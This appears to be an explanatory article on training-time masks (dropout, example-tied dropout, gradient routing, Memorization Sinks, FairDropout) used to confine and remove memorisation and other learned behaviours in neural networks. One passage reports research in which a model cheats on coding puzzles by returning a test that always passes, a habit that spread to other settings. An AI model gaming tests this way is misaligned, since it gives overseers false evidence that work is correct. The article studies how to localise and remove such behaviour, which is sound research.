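# Masking Parts of a Neural Network to Localise Learned Behaviours

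## What it means to confine a behaviour to part of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program runs the network on one example after another and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to improve the output. The large language models behind today's chatbots have billions of parameters, and normally nobody can say which of them hold a particular thing the model has learned. Facts, skills and bad habits are all spread over the same parameters, so it is hard to find one of them afterwards and even harder to remove it without damaging the others.

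Some researchers therefore try to choose in advance where a network will learn a behaviour. Their methods give each training example a mask, a list of numbers, usually 0s and 1s, that switches parts of the network, or the updates to those parts, on or off. If the masks work, the chosen behaviour collects in a known region, which the developer can later switch off. "Behaviour" here means anything a network learns in training, from a single fact to a memorised page or a habit of cheating. It is an open question how well such masks keep an unwanted behaviour from spreading, and how much useful learning they prevent.

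### How a network computes and learns

A neuron is the smallest working part of a network. It multiplies each number it receives by a parameter, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One common choice is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation, which the neurons of the next layer take as input. A forward pass is one run from the input through all the layers to the output.

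A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next; Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a non-technical guide for researchers, likens the loss to surprise. In numbers, it is the negative logarithm of that probability: about 0.7 if the model gave the right token an even chance, 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. The backward pass works from the loss back towards the first layer and computes, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. This figure is the gradient. The update then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

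new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

A parameter whose gradient is zero gets no push from that example.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each contain attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. The attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and the MLP layer then works on each position separately. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and an MLP layer combines them into the single idea of the Golden Gate Bridge. An MLP layer has a row of neurons, often several thousand, and a second set of weights that turns their activations back into a vector of the original size. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a model's parameters, according to Barolo.

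Each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the total after any layer as the input's vector plus everything the heads and MLP layers have added so far. Zeroing one head or one MLP neuron removes one term from the sum and leaves that layer's other terms unchanged, although later layers then compute on a changed input. This makes heads and neurons convenient units to reserve. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each block of a 254-million-parameter model to hold knowledge of biology.

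Developers seldom train a large model from nothing for each new purpose. They take a pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Often they freeze the original parameters and train only an adapter, a small set of new ones. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a widely used kind, low-rank adaptation. A weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns stays fixed, and training adjusts two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), so that the layer computes

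h = W₀x + BAx

The rank r can be very small. For a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, a size used in GPT-3, full training adjusts 151 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 4 adjusts about 98,000. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first, and subtracting BA later restores the original weights. An adapter is therefore a part of the network that can easily be switched off. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use this property with a different kind of adapter, made of extra neurons alongside every MLP layer of a frozen model. They train two adapters, one to keep and one to discard.

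### All, and only, the parameters behind a behaviour

The blogger guydar, in *Localization By Design via Semantic Dropout Masks*, defines localisation as the ability to isolate "all and only" the weights that correspond to a behaviour. If the isolated region misses some of those weights, the behaviour survives when the region is removed. If it includes weights that other behaviours need, removing it damages those behaviours too. guydar calls the definition idealised and accepts a small effect on other behaviours and some remnant of the removed one. Perfect separation would also require the number of parameters to grow in step with the number of behaviours.

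Ordinary training does not come close to confining a behaviour to part of a network, because units serve several behaviours at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage and collaborators developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network can represent more features (distinct pieces of information) than it has neurons if each feature corresponds to a direction across several neurons rather than to a single neuron.

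A small example shows why this makes a feature hard to remove. Suppose two neurons, whose activations may be negative, represent three features that point in directions 120 degrees apart: (0, 1), (−0.87, −0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). When only one feature is active, the two activations identify it. Features interfere when they are active together, but this seldom happens if each is rare. If the first feature is unwanted, a developer could zero the second neuron, which carries all of it, but the other two features would lose part of their signal. Zeroing the first neuron instead would leave the unwanted feature untouched and remove most of the other two. The developer therefore can't remove the first feature by zeroing neurons without also weakening the others.

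Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even where there are enough neurons for every feature. Under either explanation, these neurons pose the same problem for anyone trying to remove a single behaviour. Barez and colleagues also warn that finding a mechanism, and confirming by experiment that it produces a behaviour, does not guarantee control over that behaviour. One reason is the "hydra effect", in which other parts of the network compensate for a part that has been removed. Memorised text is no easier to remove, because ordinary training entangles it with general language ability, as Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found in *Memorization Sinks*.

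Earlier work found that models from which researchers had pruned a concept could relearn it very quickly. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this may be because the right parameters are hard to find after training. It proposes controlling, during training, which part of the network learns a behaviour.

### What runs and what learns

Masks can control computation and learning separately. A forward mask determines which units help compute the output for an example. A gradient mask leaves the output unchanged and determines which parameters the example can update.

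For a unit with activation a and mask value m, a forward mask passes on m × a. Cloud and colleagues build their gradient mask from the expression

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but counts as a constant in the backward pass. The sum always equals a, so the forward pass stays as it was, while the gradient that flows back through the unit shrinks to m times its usual size. With m = 0, the weights that feed the unit get no update through it. The weights leading out of it can still change, and for that reason among others Shilov and colleagues mask the gradients of the parameters themselves.

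A forward mask affects learning too. A unit that it switches off contributes nothing to the loss, so the unit's own weights have a gradient of zero and learn nothing from that example. A gradient mask leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the whole network still runs on every example. The shared parameters, which stay in the model permanently, therefore train alongside the reserved region and may come to rely on it (co-adaptation). If they do, removing the region harms them.

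The table lists the main types. Forget data are examples of the behaviour the developer wants to confine, and retain data are examples of what the model should keep.

| Type of mask | What sets the mask | What runs in training | What learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Chance, anew at each step | A random selection of units | The units that run |
| Example-tied mask | The identity of the example | Common units, plus a few that belong to this example | The units that run |
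| Gradient mask | A label on the example or token | The whole network | Forget data: the reserved region. Other data: usually everything |
| Masks on both passes | A label on the example or token | Forget data: the whole network. Retain data: the shared parameters only | Forget data: the reserved region. Retain data: the shared parameters |

Dropout is a long-established way to make networks less dependent on particular units. Its mask is chosen at random, regardless of the example's content, so no behaviour gathers in a particular part of the network. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) replaced the random mask with a fixed assignment. Some neurons always run, and each training example has a few more that run whenever that example comes up. These extra neurons are meant to store whatever the network memorises about the example.

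The last row of the table describes Shilov and colleagues' method, which adds a category of unlabelled examples that use and update the whole network. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar pair of masks to a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate subnetworks called experts. On general text, the router cannot select the experts that the developers reserved for hazardous knowledge. On hazardous text, those are the only experts that learn, though the router also learns.

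### How to tell whether the behaviour is confined

To check whether a behaviour is confined to the reserved region, the developer ablates that region after training by setting its parameters or activations to zero. Cloud and colleagues then take three measurements. In one experiment, they trained a small model on children's stories and treated the stories that mention forests, trees or woodland as forget data. The first two measurements are the loss on those stories, which should rise after ablation, and the loss on all other stories, which should not. The third is a relearning test, in which they retrain the ablated model on a little forget data, in this case 64 stories, and measure how far the loss falls again.

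An ablated model may give the correct tokens extremely low probabilities, which inflates the forget loss without showing how much knowledge the model has lost. Shilov and colleagues correct for this by training a small adjustment to the model's output probabilities before measuring the loss. General damage to the model also raises the forget loss, so they compare methods at equal loss on retain data. The natural baseline is a model whose developers filtered the forget data out before training, because with a perfect filter it would have had no training examples of the behaviour.

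The relearning test distinguishes removing knowledge from hiding it. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned several models on an even mixture of biology and other Wikipedia articles until each predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything. The ablated model needed 350 steps, the same as a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment, and slightly more than the 325 needed by a model trained without the biology articles alone. A model treated with RMU, a standard method that corrupts a finished model's internal representations of an unwanted topic, needed only 50, so RMU had evidently left most of the knowledge in place.

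The ablated model may have recovered slowly partly because it was somewhat worse at everything. When the same researchers started the filtered models from an earlier, equally weak stage of training, the ablated model's recovery in the later steps matched that of the model trained without biology articles. Masking still did well, but not clearly better than filtering. The amounts of data also differ enormously between papers. The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology text, far more than 64 short stories, so "robust to relearning" means little unless the reader knows how much relearning the experimenters tried.

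### Wanted and unwanted generalisation

A network generalises when it applies what it learned from its training examples to new inputs. This is the purpose of training, but it is also how unwanted behaviour spreads. A coding exercise that Ward and colleagues use illustrates both. The model receives a few whole numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression that equals the target and uses each number once. Given 3, 5 and 7 and the target 26, it could answer 3 × 7 + 5. It also returns a function that tests its answer, and it earns full reward if the answer passes. The model can therefore earn the reward either by solving the puzzle or by returning a test that always passes.

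Suppose a model trained on programming puzzles learns both to solve them honestly and to cheat. If it then solves new puzzles and writes better Python in other programs, that is wanted generalisation. If it also starts to rewrite the tests when a customer asks for working software, that is unwanted generalisation, in which a behaviour learned on some inputs spreads to inputs where nobody wants it. Ward and colleagues found that the adapter which had learned to cheat sometimes cheated in different ways in other environments, and they cite research suggesting that the habit could extend to deception and sabotaging research.

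A single training example can teach both the behaviour to be confined and skills worth keeping. For example, an attempt in which the model fakes the test may also contain a sensible reading of the problem and much correct Python. If a mask confines everything learned from that attempt to the reserved region, ablating the region removes the Python along with the cheating, unless the shared parameters have learned the Python from other examples. Letting the shared parameters learn from the attempt preserves the Python, but they may also learn some of the cheating.

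## How random dropout differs from masks that depend on the input

Dropout also switches off part of a network for each training example, but it chooses that part at random. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced it to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely but does much worse on new ones. Dropout tends to spread each behaviour more widely through the network than ordinary training does, whereas a mask that depends on the input can concentrate a behaviour in a smaller part of it.

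### A new mask at every step

Each time an example comes up in training, dropout multiplies every unit's activation a by a mask value m, which it draws anew:

m = 1 with probability p, and m = 0 with probability 1 − p

Hinton and colleagues kept each unit between input and output with probability p = 0.5, so about half of them ran and learned at any step. After training, all units run on every input. About twice as many units are then active as during training, so Hinton and colleagues halved the weights leading out of each unit. For other values of p, the developer multiplies these weights by p. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, note that dividing the surviving activations by p during training works equally well, and the weights then need no change after training.

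On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best earlier network with a plain design made 160 errors on the test images. Dropout reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a random 20% of the pixels reduced it to about 110.

One of the original explanations for why dropout works is that it averages many networks. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ smaller ones, one for each choice of units to keep. Each training step slightly updates one of these, chosen at random, and they all share weights. The full network with scaled weights then approximates the average of their predictions. Srivastava and colleagues had to run about 50 of the smaller networks on each MNIST image and average their predictions to match the full network's accuracy.

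The other explanation is that dropout reduces co-adaptation. In ordinary training, a unit's gradient depends on what all the other units are doing, so the unit may learn to correct the mistakes of one particular other unit. Corrections like this fit the training data but often fail on new data. Dropout removes that other unit half the time, so each unit has to be useful in many different combinations. Srivastava and colleagues trained two networks, one with dropout and one without, to reproduce MNIST digits using 256 hidden units each. They performed about equally well, but individual units in the dropout network detected edges, strokes and spots, while those in the other network didn't seem to detect anything meaningful.

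### Why dropout spreads what a network learns

A small calculation shows that dropout discourages both co-adaptation and concentration. Suppose several units must together produce an output of 1, and the loss is the squared error. Unit i contributes aᵢ when all units run, and the contributions add up to 1. If dropout divides the surviving contributions by p, the output is still 1 on average, but it varies from step to step, and the average loss is

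(1 − p)/p × (a₁² + a₂² + …)

For p = 0.5 the factor in front is 1, so the average loss is just the sum of the squares.

| Contributions | Average loss under dropout | Output of the finished network without its first unit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and −2 | 13 | −2 |
| 1, from a single unit | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 from each of ten units | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Without dropout, all four arrangements have zero loss, so training does not favour any of them. Dropout greatly raises the loss of the first, a co-adapted pair, which helps anyone who later wants to remove a unit without harming the rest. But it also gives the second arrangement, in which a single known unit holds everything, a higher loss than the two that divide the work between units. Dropout pushes training towards the fourth arrangement, although a developer who wanted to ablate the behaviour would much prefer the second.

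*On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (2018) proves that in linear networks with one hidden layer, at any nonzero dropout rate, every local minimum of the training objective gives all the hidden units weight vectors of equal length. Real networks are not linear, and their units do not become copies of one another. Srivastava and colleagues argue that exact copies would protect poorly against dropout, just as repeating a message protects it poorly from noise.

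Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, reasoned that a network that memorises may still make copies of what it learns, but only enough to survive the dropout rate used in training. They trained small networks on MNIST images with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising, and dropped 10, 20 or 30% of the units at each step. They then removed more and more units from the trained networks. Accuracy on the training images hardly changed until the share of units removed reached the dropout rate, then soon fell. Dropout did hinder memorising, since these networks took longer to train and fitted the labels less well at higher dropout rates.

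Dropout does not always prevent co-adaptation. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) shows that dropout can produce negative weights even when the correct output is a positive multiple of the inputs, which is arguably a form of co-adaptation.

With random dropout, repeated passes over the data spread what is learned from each example across more units. If half the units are kept on each of ten passes, the chance that a given unit is off every time a given example comes up is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. In a layer of 1,000 units, about one will never be trained on the example, and the average unit will be trained on it five times. If a fixed mask instead assigns the example the same 50 units on every pass, those 50 are trained on it ten times and the other 950 never are.

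The contrast is weaker if the network is trained on the example only once, as is common in the pretraining of large language models. Dropout then also prevents half the units from learning from that example. But a fact or habit usually appears in many documents, and dropout draws a new mask for each one.

### What changes when the input sets the mask

Hinton and colleagues had already suggested in 2012 that the dropout probabilities could be a learned function of the input, hoping to improve accuracy on data with several different regimes. Confining a learned behaviour to part of the network depends most on giving an example the same mask every time it appears.

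In *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance*, Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) kept dropout's random masks, with p = 0.5, but gave each training example one mask for the whole of training, which they could regenerate at any time from a fixed random seed. Half of the units subject to masking therefore never learned from a given example. They applied this method to adapters on BERT, an early language model, and trained it to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. When they ran each training example through the half that had learned from it, the loss fell as it normally does in training. In the other half, the loss stayed close to the loss on reviews that the model had never seen.

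Fixed masks lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 88.3% with 5,000 training examples, but only from 90.5% to 90.2% with 20,000. In an image classifier, they lowered it from 92.0% to 86.2%, and adding ordinary dropout raised it to 91.3%. The image classifier had unmasked early layers that learned from every example, and Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledged that this made the separation incomplete.

Consistency also matters when the mask covers tokens instead of units. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, left a fraction of the tokens, such as one in four, out of the loss, so the model was not trained to predict them. They chose these tokens with a hash, a function that turns the preceding tokens into a number, so a repeated passage had the same gaps every time. In a deliberately extreme test, they trained a model with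 7 billion parameters for 100 passes on 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorised 84 of them word for word under standard training and none with the gaps. Hans and colleagues argue that random gaps, or random dropout of weights, would eventually let the model learn the whole passage, because each repeat would hide something different.

Such consistency is easy to lose in real data. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an openly released language model, reports this problem with gaps chosen by a hash of the 50 preceding tokens. Copies of the same book differed in their line breaks or tokenisation, and a shift of one token was enough to change the gaps. The model could then learn from one copy the tokens hidden in another, and so memorise the entire text. Ghosal and colleagues, who give each document its own selection of memorisation neurons, tested how much inconsistency their method tolerates by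 sometimes giving a repeated story the wrong identity, and hence the wrong mask. Memorisation stayed well isolated when this happened up to 10% of the time, but much less so at 50%.

Overlap between masks matters as well. If two unrelated examples have independent masks that each keep a fraction p of the units, they share a fraction p² of all the units. Training on one example therefore updates a fraction p of the units the other uses, which is half of them at p = 0.5. Ghosal and colleagues got their best results when each document used 30% of the memorisation neurons, while at 70% the isolation broke down. They suspect that at 70% other documents too often disturbed what a neuron had stored. Even at 30%, each memorisation neuron is shared by about three documents in ten. guydar's untested proposal is a much smaller p of 1 in 10,000, at which two unrelated inputs would share one parameter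 in 100 million, or a few dozen in a model with several billion parameters.

A separate random mask for each example can confine only what is specific to that example. Suppose a habit appears in 1,000 training examples, and each has its own random mask that leaves each maskable unit active with probability p = 0.3. Every maskable unit then learns from about 300 of those examples, and the habit spreads almost as it would under dropout. To confine the habit to one set of units, its examples need to share a mask. A developer can arrange this with labels or, as guydar suggests, by computing the mask from the meaning of the text so that similar inputs activate similar sets of units.

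The two kinds of mask also differ in what ablation can remove after training. If a network was trained with 20% dropout, removing a random 20% of its units afterwards will barely change its behaviour, so any unwanted behaviours will remain. When the mask instead assigns each training example its own memorisation neurons, a new input has none, so Maini and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues switch off all the memorisation neurons for testing. This removes what the examples taught only to those neurons.

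Like dropout, such forward masks make it hard for the shared neurons to become dependent on any one set of memorisation neurons, because they run with a different set for each example. A gradient mask doesn't prevent this co-adaptation, and Ghosal and colleagues prove for a simple linear network that it can occur.

### Dropout and example-tied masks on the same wrong labels

Maini and colleagues compared the two. They randomly mislabelled 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network can learn these wrong labels only by memorising the images. They then trained the same type of image classifier in three ways, each for 50 passes through the training data. The first used ordinary dropout, the second was a sparse network with 40% of the usual parameters, and the third used example-tied dropout, with 40% of the neurons always active and a few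 more assigned to each image. The table gives the share of training images to which each network assigned the training label.

| Training method | Correctly labelled images | Wrongly labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout | 100% | 99.5% |
| Sparse network | 100% | 99.8% |
| Example-tied dropout, after removal of the memorisation neurons | 90.8% | 3.1% |

The sparse network rules out the simple explanation that a network with fewer working parts has no room to memorise. The result for ordinary dropout is expected, because if 40% of the units run at each step, the chance that a given unit misses an image on all 50 passes is 0.6⁵⁰, less than one in 100 billion. Practically every unit therefore took part in learning every wrong label. Srivastava and colleagues had already found that dropout brought no improvement when a network had only 100 or 500 MNIST images to learn from, because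 the network could still overfit them even with dropout.

The table compares complete networks with one that has lost some of its neurons. Before the removal, the example-tied network also fitted 99.3% of the wrong labels, so its masks had not stopped it from memorising. They had put the memorised labels in neurons that Maini and colleagues could delete. Ordinary dropout creates no such set of neurons. After the removal, the network fitted 3.1% of the wrong labels, well below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes, which suggests that it usually recognised the true class. However, it now got about 9% of the correctly labelled training images wrong.

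### Are models trained without dropout easier to edit?

If dropout spreads facts over more of the network, models trained without it should be easier to edit. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025), researchers pretrained language models with and without dropout in a single pass over the data, then tried to change what the models had learned. Some were masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words, so "masked" here refers to hidden words rather than switched-off units. One editing method, MEND, uses a small additional network to turn the gradient for a desired correction into a change to the model's weights. The other, ReFT, adjusts the model's internal activations without changing its weights.

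With enough training, MEND edits worked better on the models without dropout, while ReFT worked equally well on both kinds. The researchers suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit may change one copy and miss the others. This agrees with the calculation above and could also explain the result for ReFT, which does not need to find the weights that store a fact. But they did not look for the copies or directly test where the models stored anything. The models without dropout were also better at predicting text, judging grammar and, after fine-tuning, answering questions, so they may have been easier to edit simply because they were better models.

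A model trained without dropout can still show the hydra effect and be hard to ablate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), researchers removed attention layers from a language model trained without dropout. A later attention layer then had a much larger effect on the output and partly made up for the loss, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Ordinary training had evidently produced this backup, so leaving out dropout is not enough to make a behaviour removable.

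## Masks tied to individual training examples

Memorisation is a natural first behaviour to confine because each memorised item comes from a particular training example, so a developer can tie a mask to that example. Such masks would be unnecessary if ordinary training already kept memorised material in one part of the network. Many researchers believed that it did, in the last few layers of image classifiers. Maini and colleagues tested this belief before designing their own masks.

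### Where ordinary training stores memorised examples

Maini and colleagues trained networks on images of which 10% had wrong labels, as in their comparison with dropout. In one test, they saved a network's weights after every pass through the data, then replaced one layer of the finished network with its version from an earlier pass. Before the 30th pass, the network fitted fewer than 20% of the wrong labels, so rewinding a layer that stored them to that stage should remove them. Rewinding the last layers had little effect. The layers that mattered differed between types of network, and they also mattered for the correctly labelled images.

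In another test, they reset one layer to its untrained state, froze the rest and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images alone. For most layers, the network again predicted nearly all the wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce them. Where the wrong labels did not come back, the result proves less, because the retrained layer may just have learned a different solution.

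Maini and colleagues then searched for the single neuron whose removal would most raise the loss on a given image while keeping the loss on other images low. They set that neuron to zero and repeated the search until the network changed its prediction for the image. In convolutional layers, they removed a whole channel, a group of activations that share the same weights. Changing the prediction took 5.1 removals on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The removed neurons were spread across many layers. Removing those for a mislabelled image reduced accuracy on the rest of the training set less than removing those for a correctly labelled image.

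This suggests that a few neurons hold each memorised label, but that these neurons differ between images and are spread across the network. The figure of 5.1 may understate how many neurons are involved, because it counts only those that must be removed to change the prediction, and a wrong label may be easy to change when the rest of the network favours the right one. Memory of unusual but correctly labelled images seems to be spread even more widely. When Maini and colleagues repeated the retraining test on these images, they could retrain any layer on typical images alone and still recover the unusual ones.

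### Removing memorised text after training

If a few neurons hold each memorised item, a developer might be able to find and delete them after training. Ghosal and colleagues tried this on a language model with 344 million parameters. They trained it on 20,000 short children's stories that it saw once and 100 that it saw 128 times. In a second version, they added a string of random tokens to each of the 100 repeated stories, and the model had to memorise the strings. They used two methods to find the responsible neurons. One trains a mask to pick them out, and the other, integrated gradients, scores each neuron by its contribution to the prediction.

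Neither method worked well on the stories. Integrated gradients removed the random strings very effectively and did little other damage, but it removed much less of the natural text. Pruning with the trained mask damaged the model in both versions, more so when the memorised text was natural. Many studies of memorisation use random strings because they are easy to track, so their results may understate how hard it is to remove a news article or a book.

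Ghosal and colleagues explain the difference with a proof for a simple linear network. Under certain starting conditions, training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose memorising a text requires a change of size Δ in the output. Storing it in a separate direction adds Δ² to the sum. Spreading it over k directions that the network already uses for general ability adds at most 2Δ²/k, which is a tenth of Δ² if k is 20. Training therefore mixes the memorised text with general ability even when a separate direction is available. The proof relies on strong assumptions, but dropout spreads a behaviour over many units for a similar mathematical reason.

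Studies of other models have met the same difficulty. *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models* (2025) reports that halving the weights of the top 10% of memorising neurons in an image generator reduced the number of extractable training images from 75 to 13, though those neurons may also contribute to the generator's general ability. *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports that pruning text-to-image diffusion models stopped the original prompts from producing memorised images. The researchers could still recover the images by optimising the numerical input that normally represents the prompt, so the pruning had not removed them from the network.

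A model can also show a low rate of memorisation because general damage has left it barely able to predict any text. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) compares two ways of removing attention heads from language models. Removing heads chosen by their effect on a language task reduced memorisation and preserved the model's ability to predict text. Removing heads at random sometimes reduced memorisation even further, but it raised GPT-2-XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from about 10 to 147.

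### How example-tied dropout works

Maini and colleagues instead chose the neurons before training. Their method, example-tied dropout, adds a mask after each layer.

1. A fixed fraction of the layer's neurons, p_gen, run for every image. These are the generalisation neurons. If p_gen is 0.4, a layer of 1,000 neurons has 400 of them.
2. The other 600 are memorisation neurons. Each training image gets a small set of these, whose size depends on a second setting, p_mem, and keeps the same set throughout training.
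3. When an image comes up, the generalisation neurons and the image's own memorisation neurons run and learn. The mask sets all the others to zero.
4. After training, the developer switches off all the memorisation neurons, and the network uses only the 400 generalisation neurons for new images.

The results show that most of the memorisation of wrong labels ends up in each image's own neurons. The procedure doesn't force this, since the generalisation neurons also learn from every image. The table gives accuracy before and after Maini and colleagues removed the memorisation neurons. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. For the mislabelled images, accuracy is the share that the network classified with the wrong label from training.

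| Dataset | Mislabelled training images | Correctly labelled training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |

Accuracy on new images rose slightly in all three cases, so the memorised labels had been reducing it. But the network also began to misclassify between 0.8% and 9% of the supposedly correctly labelled training images. Maini and colleagues found that most of these were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset. A mask tied to a single image cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on an unusual image, because in both cases the network cannot learn the label from other images.

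With a larger shared part, the network keeps more of both the correct and the wrong labels. With p_mem at 0.2, raising p_gen from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images that the network kept from 86.9% to 95.0%, and the share of wrong labels it kept from 2.8% to 6.9%. Even at the highest p_gen, the generalisation neurons held few of the wrong labels.

### FairDropout and misleading shortcuts

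*FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) applied the same masks to a form of unwanted generalisation. A classifier often learns a shortcut that holds for most of its training examples but fails for a minority. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell whether a person has blond hair. Blond men make up less than 1% of the training photographs, so a network can do well by learning that men are not blond. It then misclassifies most of the blond men in new photographs.

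An ordinary network classified the blond men in its training data correctly but did much worse on new ones. Nanfack and Belilovsky used the neuron search described above and found that they could flip predictions for blond men by removing fewer neurons than for other people. Removing the neurons critical to the prediction for one blond man improved accuracy on new images from the group the network classified worst in about 75% of cases. They concluded that the network had memorised these men as exceptions instead of learning to use their hair to classify them.

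In the first test on CelebA, p_gen and p_mem were both 0.2. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, 200 would then run for every photograph, and each photograph would also have 160 of the remaining 800 assigned to it. Accuracy on the worst group levelled off at about 45% with the memorisation neurons on, as in ordinary training, and was about 80% with them off.

This comparison overstates the benefit, because ordinary training does better than 45% with well-chosen settings. The next table gives worst-group accuracy from a standard benchmark, where Nanfack and Belilovsky tuned their method without using group labels. The last column shows the best result among the other methods they compared, excluding combinations with FairDropout.

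| Dataset | Task and misleading cue | Ordinary training | FairDropout | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour; sex | 69.1% | 75.6% | 74.1% |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog; indoors or outdoors | 82.1% | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird; land or water behind it | 57.6% | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences; negation | 66.4% | 70.3% | 66.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Healthy chest X-ray or not; race and sex | 68.6% | 70.6% | 68.7% |

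FairDropout beat ordinary training on all five datasets, but by only two to four percentage points on three of them. On Waterbirds, it did much worse than a method that retrains only the last layer, although the two combined reached 89.9%. FairDropout's performance also depends heavily on its settings. With p_mem at 0.1, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 71.7% for a p_gen of 0.2 but 56.1% for a p_gen of 0.5, well below ordinary training. On the X-rays, all three settings in the same comparison did worse than ordinary training.

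It is also unclear why the method works. If the memorisation neurons fit the blond men, the shared neurons may learn less about hair. Removing the memorisation neurons could then make the network rely on the shortcut even more, but in the experiments it relied on it less. Nanfack and Belilovsky acknowledge that they assume the shared neurons memorise less and have not examined this closely. The experiments show that an example-tied mask can reduce unwanted generalisation, but they don't show that the removed neurons contained the shortcut.

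### Memorization Sinks

In a language model, the problem is usually a passage that appears many times in the training data, such as a popular poem or a licence agreement. Ghosal and colleagues adapted example-tied masks to this case and called the method Memorization Sinks. Each document has an identifier, and a random number generator seeded with it selects the document's memorisation neurons, or sinks, so every copy of the document activates the same ones. In the small experiments, the identifier was the story's number in the dataset. In the larger ones, it was a hash of the document's tokens, and the program computed each mask when it was needed instead of preparing masks for a billion tokens in advance.

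The masks apply only to the MLP layers, each of which has 4,096 neurons in the model with 344 million parameters. About 2,870 of these neurons (70%) run for all text, and the other 1,230 or so are sinks. Each story uses 30% of the sinks, or about 370 per layer. There are far more stories than sinks in a layer, so different stories have to use some of the same sinks.

#### Why memorised detail builds up in the sinks

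Training on one text partly overwrites what the network has memorised from another. General knowledge of the language survives because almost every text reinforces it. A memorised passage fades between its appearances in training because only the passage itself reinforces it. Every training step can overwrite what the shared neurons have memorised, but a sink can be overwritten only when a text that uses it comes up.

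Ghosal and colleagues derive bounds on this effect for a simplified layer. Suppose that k of N training steps use the repeated passage. If a single constant c stands in for the slightly different constants in their two bounds, the amounts memorised are roughly

shared neurons: γ × [k(1 − c) − (N − k)εc]

sinks: γ × [k(1 − c) − p(N − k)εc]

Here γ is the learning rate, p is the fraction of other texts that activate a given sink, and ε measures how similar the neurons' activations are on the passage and on other texts. The two lines differ only in the p in the second. Suppose the passage appears every 40 steps, each appearance adds 1 unit of memory, and each of the 39 steps in between removes 0.02 units from any active neuron. The shared neurons lose 0.78 units between appearances and keep 0.22. With p at 0.3, the sinks lose about 0.23 and keep 0.77.

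The advantage then grows, because once the sinks predict the passage well, the loss on it is small and further training on it changes the shared neurons little. The training curves are consistent with this. When Ghosal and colleagues repeated a single story every 40 steps, an ordinary model kept learning and forgetting it, and its loss swung widely. The loss swung less in the model with sinks. In the experiment with 100 repeated stories, the shared neurons seem to have memorised some of the text early on and lost part of it later.

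Memorization Sinks depend on updates from other texts overwriting memorised passages. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence of this overwriting in Pythia, a family of language models with publicly available training data and intermediate versions. The study measured whether a training update helps or harms the prediction of a memorised passage. For passages that appear more than five times in the data, updates from other texts were harmful through most of training, so the passages needed repetition to stay memorised.

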